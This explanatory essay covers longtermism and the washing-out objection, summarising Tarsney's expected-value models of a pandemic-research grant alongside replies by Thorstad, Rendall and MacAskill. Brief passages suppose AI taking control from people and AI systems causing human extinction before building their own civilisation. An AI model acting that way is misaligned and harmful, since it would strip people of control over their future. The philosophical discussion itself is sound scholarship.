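MacAskill thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and is more likely than not to lead to explosive technological progress. Even a small lead could then give one country or alliance far more power than all the others. Many rulers have tried to make their beliefs permanent with much weaker tools. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had disappeared from Europe by 1350.

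MacAskill expects the variance in the value of the future to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI taking control from people. Variance measures how widely the possible outcomes are spread around their average. The estimate averages over different ways this century could go, so it is consistent with a one in three chance that everything gets settled and a two in three chance that nothing does, or with a partial lock-in that is certain to happen.

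On either reading, most of today's uncertainty would remain. Variance is based on squared differences, so when it falls by a third, the typical distance of outcomes from the average falls by only about 18 per cent. The estimate concerns how good the future will be and does not directly predict which governments or beliefs will exist. MacAskill gives reasons for expecting some lock-in this century but does not derive the figure of a third from them, so it is a personal judgement. Someone who doubts that AGI systems can keep their goals for millions of years should choose a lower figure.

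## Models of whether present choices still matter in the far future

The effects of what people do today may fade until nothing predictable is left, unless something locks in a society's values or institutions. Philosophers call this the *washing-out* objection to *longtermism*, the view that people should choose their actions mainly for their effects on the far future. Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (2023), traces the worry back to G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that it would be irrational to rely on a forecast of effects more than a few centuries ahead. Tarsney then tries to work out how quickly effects would have to fade for the objection to succeed.

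### Four conditions for a lasting difference

An action makes a lasting difference if it moves the world into one state when it would otherwise have been in another, and the world then stays there. Tarsney gives four conditions for this to be worth attempting:

- Importance: the new state is much better than the alternative.
- Tractability: people can make the new state significantly more likely.
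- Persistence: once the world is in the new state, it tends to remain there.
- Persistence of the alternative: without the action, the world would have remained in the worse state.

The last condition matters because if a reform would have happened 50 years later anyway, bringing it forward makes only 50 years' difference, even if the reform then lasts for ever. The effect must also be important. Someone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep underground can be fairly sure that it will still be there in 1 Myr, but its survival will not benefit anyone.

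A *nullifying event* is a later event that wipes out the difference an action made. If the action saved civilisation from extinction, a nullifying event could be a catastrophe that destroyed it anyway, or the rise of a new civilisation that would have taken its place. Tarsney calls the combined yearly rate of both kinds r. In the toy society that switches between forms A and B, r is a + b, the rate at which the influence of the starting form fades.

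### Two ways to spend a million dollars

Tarsney compares two grants of $1 million. One pays for public health programmes in poor countries, which save a life for about every $3,000 spent. Each life saved adds 30 years of healthy life, so the grant produces 10,000 extra years in total. The other pays for research on preventing pandemics that could destroy civilisation. Tarsney counts only the benefits of the second grant that arrive more than 1,000 years from now.

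The research grant raises the chance that civilisation survives the next 1,000 years by a small amount, p. To estimate p, Tarsney supposes that if all of humanity spent those 1,000 years working only on survival, the chance of survival would rise by 1 percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, or two-trillionths of that effort, so p is 2 × 10^(−14). Tarsney chose this figure to be unfavourable to longtermism. An estimate by Todd implies that p is 1 in 10 million, 5 million times as high.

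If civilisation never leaves Earth and stays the same size, the expected value of the research grant is

p × v × (1 − e^(−rT))/r

where v is the value of one year of civilisation and T is the time at which it must end. Tarsney sets v at 6 billion years of healthy life, roughly today's level, and T at 500 Myr. The last part of the formula, (1 − e^(−rT))/r, is the average number of years for which the difference lasts.

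The second model assumes that people start to settle other stars 1,000 years from now. The value then grows as they reach more stars:

p × ∫₀ᵀ [v + w × n(st)] e^(−rt) dt

Here w is the yearly value of each settled star, s is the speed of expansion, and n(st) is the number of stars within the distance that settlers have covered by time t. Tarsney sets s at 10 per cent of the speed of light and w at 300 million years of healthy life. T is now 100 trillion years, when the last stars should burn out. Within the Milky Way,

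n(x) = (4/3)πdx³

where x is the distance in light-years and d is 2.2 × 10^(−5) stars per cubic light-year. Beyond 130,000 light-years, the edge of the galaxy in this model, the density of stars drops to about 3 × 10^(−10).

The table gives the value of the research grant as a multiple of the health grant's.

| Nullifying events per year (r) | Average time the difference lasts on Earth | Value if Earth-bound | Value with settlement |
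|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 years | 0.00012 | 3.3 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 years | 0.0012 | 33,000 |
| 1 in a million | 1 Myr | 0.012 | 47 million |
| 1 in 10 million | 10 Myr | 0.12 | 1.5 billion |
| 1 in 100 million | 99 Myr | 1.2 | 450 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 393 Myr | 4.7 | 4 × 10^15 |

The research grant is the better choice if r is below 0.000135 per year with settlement, or below 0.000000012 without it. The second threshold is very hard to meet, because the difference would have to last more than 83 Myr on average. But this threshold depends heavily on the cautious values for p and v. If p were one in 10 billion and civilisation on Earth became 100 times as valuable as today's, it would rise to 0.006 per year.

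### A rate nobody can measure

With settlement, the value of the grant is very sensitive to r. As long as most of the benefit comes from within the galaxy, halving r makes the grant about 16 times as valuable. The difference it makes lasts twice as long, and the settled region has time to grow much larger.

No evidence gives a precise value for r. The 200,000-year record of *Homo sapiens* suggests that the natural risk of extinction is below about 1 in 87,000 per year, but it doesn't cover human-made dangers or replacement civilisations. Tarsney is fairly confident that r is below 1 in 100 per year, and sees no clear reason to rule out values as low as 10^(−20). Across that range, a difference made on Earth could last from 100 years to the full 500 Myr.

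The rate of nullifying events, r, also determines which part of the future matters. In the settlement model, 99 per cent of the grant's expected value arrives within about 1 Myr if r is 1 in 100,000 per year, and within 83 Myr if r is 1 in 10 million. Events 100 Myr from now therefore hardly affect the grant's value unless r is below about 1 in 10 million per year. Tarsney suggests that longtermists should perhaps think in thousands or millions of years instead of billions.

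The break-even rate also depends on how fast settlers spread. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) reran the settlement model with settlers who wait 1,000 years before moving on to the next star, five light-years away. This slows the expansion to 0.5 per cent of the speed of light and lowers the break-even rate from 0.000135 to 0.0000145.

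Thorstad also doubts that the population will stay near today's level. One projection he cites assumes that women will eventually average 1.66 children each. In that case only 20 to 30 billion more people would ever be born, and their lives together would be worth about as much as 300 years of civilisation in Tarsney's Earth-bound model. It also assumes that low birth rates last indefinitely, which natural selection might prevent. But many demographers doubt that high-fertility groups will reverse the decline, partly because birth rates are falling in those groups too.

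### When high risk makes prevention less valuable

People who want to prevent extinction often argue that the risk is high. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that this can weaken their case. Suppose that every century of civilisation is worth the same amount, V, and that civilisation has the same chance q of dying out in each. The expected value of the future is then

V(1 − q)/q

This is worth only four centuries if q is 20 per cent, but 999 centuries if it is 0.1 per cent.

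Suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction f. The chance of surviving the century rises by fq, and a civilisation that survives it can expect a total value of V/q. The expected gain is the product of the two, fV, which does not depend on the level of risk. A higher risk gives people more to prevent, but it also shortens the expected future of the civilisation they save. Halving a 20 per cent risk is therefore worth the same as halving a 2 per cent risk, and even eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century of civilisation.

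High risk reduces the value of prevention even more if civilisation becomes more valuable over time. If the value of each century grows with the square of its distance from now, and the risk is 20 per cent per century, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If the risk is 0.2 per cent per century, the same proportional cut is worth about 50,000 times as much as the present century.

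Thorstad accepts that prevention could be enormously valuable if the danger is temporary. Under the *time of perils* hypothesis, risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if civilisation survives the next few centuries. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, measured in centuries of civilisation, if the risk is 20 per cent per century until the dangerous period ends.

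| Length of dangerous period | Later risk of 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Even the lowest risk in the table, about 1 in a million per year, is more than 100 times too high for a 50% chance of lasting 100 million years.

### Will the risk fall?

The astronomer Carl Sagan hoped that humanity would become wise enough to control its technology, and Ord has made a similar argument. *High risk, low reward* objects that neither explains how wisdom could reduce risk by as much as their arguments require. For example, some countries already contain more than 5 per cent of the world's people, so a united world that cared about everyone would have at most 20 times as much reason to prevent extinction as those countries do now. The risk would have to fall by much more than a factor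 of 20.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model gives a more precise reason for hope. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they spend more on safety. Thorstad replies that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas the most feared risks come from new technology. Safety research can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, although AI is central to the argument that a society could become stable for millions of years.

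In *Extinction risk and longtermism* (2024), Matthew Rendall replies to Thorstad that some dangers arise only once. Nuclear war can happen in any year that nuclear weapons exist, but the arrival of AI far more capable than people may be a single transition, and a civilisation that survived it might no longer face that danger. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at 5 or 10 per cent, and calls this a subjective judgement.

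Uncertainty about r also favours long futures, as in Ord's calculation with an unknown hazard rate. If someone is 99 per cent sure that r is 1 in 10,000 per year, but thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that it is 1 in 100 million, that small chance raises the average duration of a difference made today to about 1 Myr in the Earth-bound model. This is 100 times as long as if r were certainly 1 in 10,000.

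The average is the right figure for a donor who wants to maximise expected value, but it would be a misleading forecast. In the same example, a nullifying event has an even chance of occurring within about 7,000 years, and the chance that none will occur within 1 Myr is only 1 per cent. Present choices can therefore matter enormously in expectation even if they will almost certainly make no difference after 1 Myr.

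### How small a probability is worth acting on?

Tarsney allows for this uncertainty by setting minimum probabilities for the favourable cases. He assigns at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that civilisation will settle other stars if it survives the next 1,000 years, and at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that r will be 1 in a million or lower if it does settle them. Multiplying these minimums gives a one in a million chance, which is enough to make the research grant worth 47 times as much as the health grant.

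Two further possibilities raise the multiple to about 160 billion. One is a 1 in 100 chance that settlers travel at 80 per cent of the speed of light or faster. The other is a 1 in a million chance that they use nearly all of each star's energy to run simulated minds, with the equivalent of 10^25 happy people per star. A reviewer of the paper thought the probability of such scenarios might be as low as 10^(−1,000), which Tarsney considered overconfident.

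Tarsney concludes that the washing-out objection does not defeat longtermism for people who always maximise expected value. But the research grant's advantage may depend on a combination of events with a probability of 10^(−18) or less, and many people think it is a mistake to base decisions on such remote chances. Philosophers call a willingness to do so *fanaticism*. Someone more optimistic about settlement and stability could reasonably put the probability above 10^(−8), so it is unclear how much fanaticism the argument requires.

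The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell argues that even a 1 per cent chance of a vast, safe future would make the expected stakes high. In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), Thorstad replies that nobody is entitled to assume a figure like 1 per cent without evidence. The scenario requires risk to be high now, to fall at least 10,000-fold within a few centuries, and then to stay low for perhaps a million years or more. Anyone can also invent scenarios in which the same action turns out terribly. Yetter-Chappell answers that those scenarios are far less believable than a fall in risk.

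With Tarsney's other values, the research grant is better if the chance of both settlement and a rate of 1 in a million or lower is more than about 1 in 47 million. A smaller chance is hard to justify, because settlement breaks no known physical law and the natural risk to humanity may already be as low as 1 in a million. Thorstad's objection is stronger against the scenario with 10^25 people per star, whose huge value depends on several separate guesses.

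### Is extinction a special case?

Many people who accept that most effects of present choices fade over time make an exception for extinction, because an extinct species cannot return. Tarsney similarly expects r, the rate at which later events cancel an intervention's effect, to be lower for preventing extinction than for reforming institutions or values, since later generations can undo a reform or achieve it themselves. But even if humanity never returned, another civilisation might take its place.

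In Forethought's essay on path-dependence, MacAskill estimates that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would be more than 50 per cent likely to develop a technological civilisation before the Earth became uninhabitable. If none did, he puts the chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe at about 50 per cent. With both chances at 50 per cent, the region would stay empty in a quarter of cases. If the replacements were as good as humanity's descendants, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 per cent less than if nothing replaced humanity.

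That calculation leaves out timing. If humans went extinct and another species took 100 Myr to build a civilisation, the Earth would still have none in the meantime. Aliens would probably make even less difference over the next several hundred million years, because estimates of the time until we might meet them are around a billion years or more.

An even chance of a replacement within 500 Myr corresponds to a rate of about 1.4 in a billion per year, about a ninth of the break-even rate in Tarsney's Earth-bound model. Tarsney thinks it plausible that new intelligent species would arise often enough to exceed the break-even rate on their own, but this would require an even chance of one arising within about 58 Myr.

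Human extinction caused by AI might not end civilisation, because the AI systems could go on to build their own. MacAskill points out that, in that case, preventing the extinction would improve the far future only if a civilisation under human control would be better than one run by those systems. Anyone who judges that it would be better can't consistently say that nobody can judge which kinds of civilisation are better.

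Civilisation might also persist without staying good. Its politics and morals could drift between good and terrible states, so that saving it would have almost no value on average. Tarsney doubts that the good and the bad would balance so exactly, but thinks the worry deserves more study.

### Does evolution repeat itself?

The chance of a replacement depends partly on whether evolution tends to produce the same things again. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that if the history of life started again from an early point, small accidents would send it down a different path, and nothing like humans would be likely to appear. Simon Conway Morris, another palaeontologist, argued in *Life's Solution* (2003) that evolution repeatedly produces similar solutions to the same problems, so something like human intelligence was close to inevitable.

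Conway Morris gives many examples of evolution repeating itself. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved similar eyes separately, and C4 photosynthesis has evolved at least 62 times. Intelligence has also increased in distantly related animals such as crows, dolphins and apes. But technology that builds up over many generations has appeared only in humans and their close relatives. Australia's mammals evolved largely in isolation for more than 30 million years without producing it.

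Researchers can replay evolution on a small scale. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski began growing 12 populations of bacteria from the same ancestor. All 12 evolved to grow faster, but only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate in the presence of oxygen, and it took more than 30,000 generations. When the researchers restarted that population from frozen samples, the ability evolved again mainly in samples from later generations, which suggests that it depended on earlier mutations. Common improvements may therefore be predictable even if a rare one depends on a particular history.

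A technological species might be such a rare improvement. One evolved on Earth, but this is weak evidence that another would, because only a planet where it happened could have anyone on it asking the question. But surviving mammals would already have complex brains, and some would have hands and live in groups. MacAskill's figure of more than 50 per cent is reasonable as a personal judgement, but the evidence would also allow a much lower one.

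### Unknown futures and unknown effects

The effect of an action can be predictable even when the future it changes is not. Tarsney gives the example of a society in which the quality of its values follows a random walk, moving one step up or down each year with equal probability. Nobody can predict where it will be in a million years, but moving it up one step today raises its expected position by one step at every later date.

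Conversely, the share of time the toy society spends in each form is predictable, but nobody today can affect which form it has after 100 million years.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that people know almost nothing about the effects of their actions, because even small acts change who is born later. He imagined a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman whose distant descendants include Adolf Hitler. The bandit could not have known this, and every ordinary act of mercy may have consequences as large.

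In 2016 the philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguished simple from complex forms of this problem, known as *cluelessness*. In simple cases, there is no more reason to expect the unknown effects to be good than bad. Thorstad gives the example of a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government or that person's chief opponent. If the two are equally likely, the driver can ignore both possibilities. In complex cases, there are real reasons to expect large effects in both directions, and no obvious way to weigh them.

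The research grant in Tarsney's example may be a complex case, because research on dangerous viruses could help to stop a pandemic, but a laboratory accident could also start one. Tarsney notes that p, the change in the chance of survival, can be negative. If nobody can tell whether p is positive or negative, a larger future increases the possible harm as well as the possible benefit.

Many longtermists have seen preventing extinction as a way out of cluelessness, since people can identify some dangers today and work to reduce them. Thorstad is less hopeful because well-known calculations have left out continuing risk and changes in population, each of which can greatly alter the result, so they may have left out other important factors too. Cluelessness is least troubling when an action has a well-understood mechanism and few side effects, as with tracking asteroids by telescope, though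 not deflecting them.
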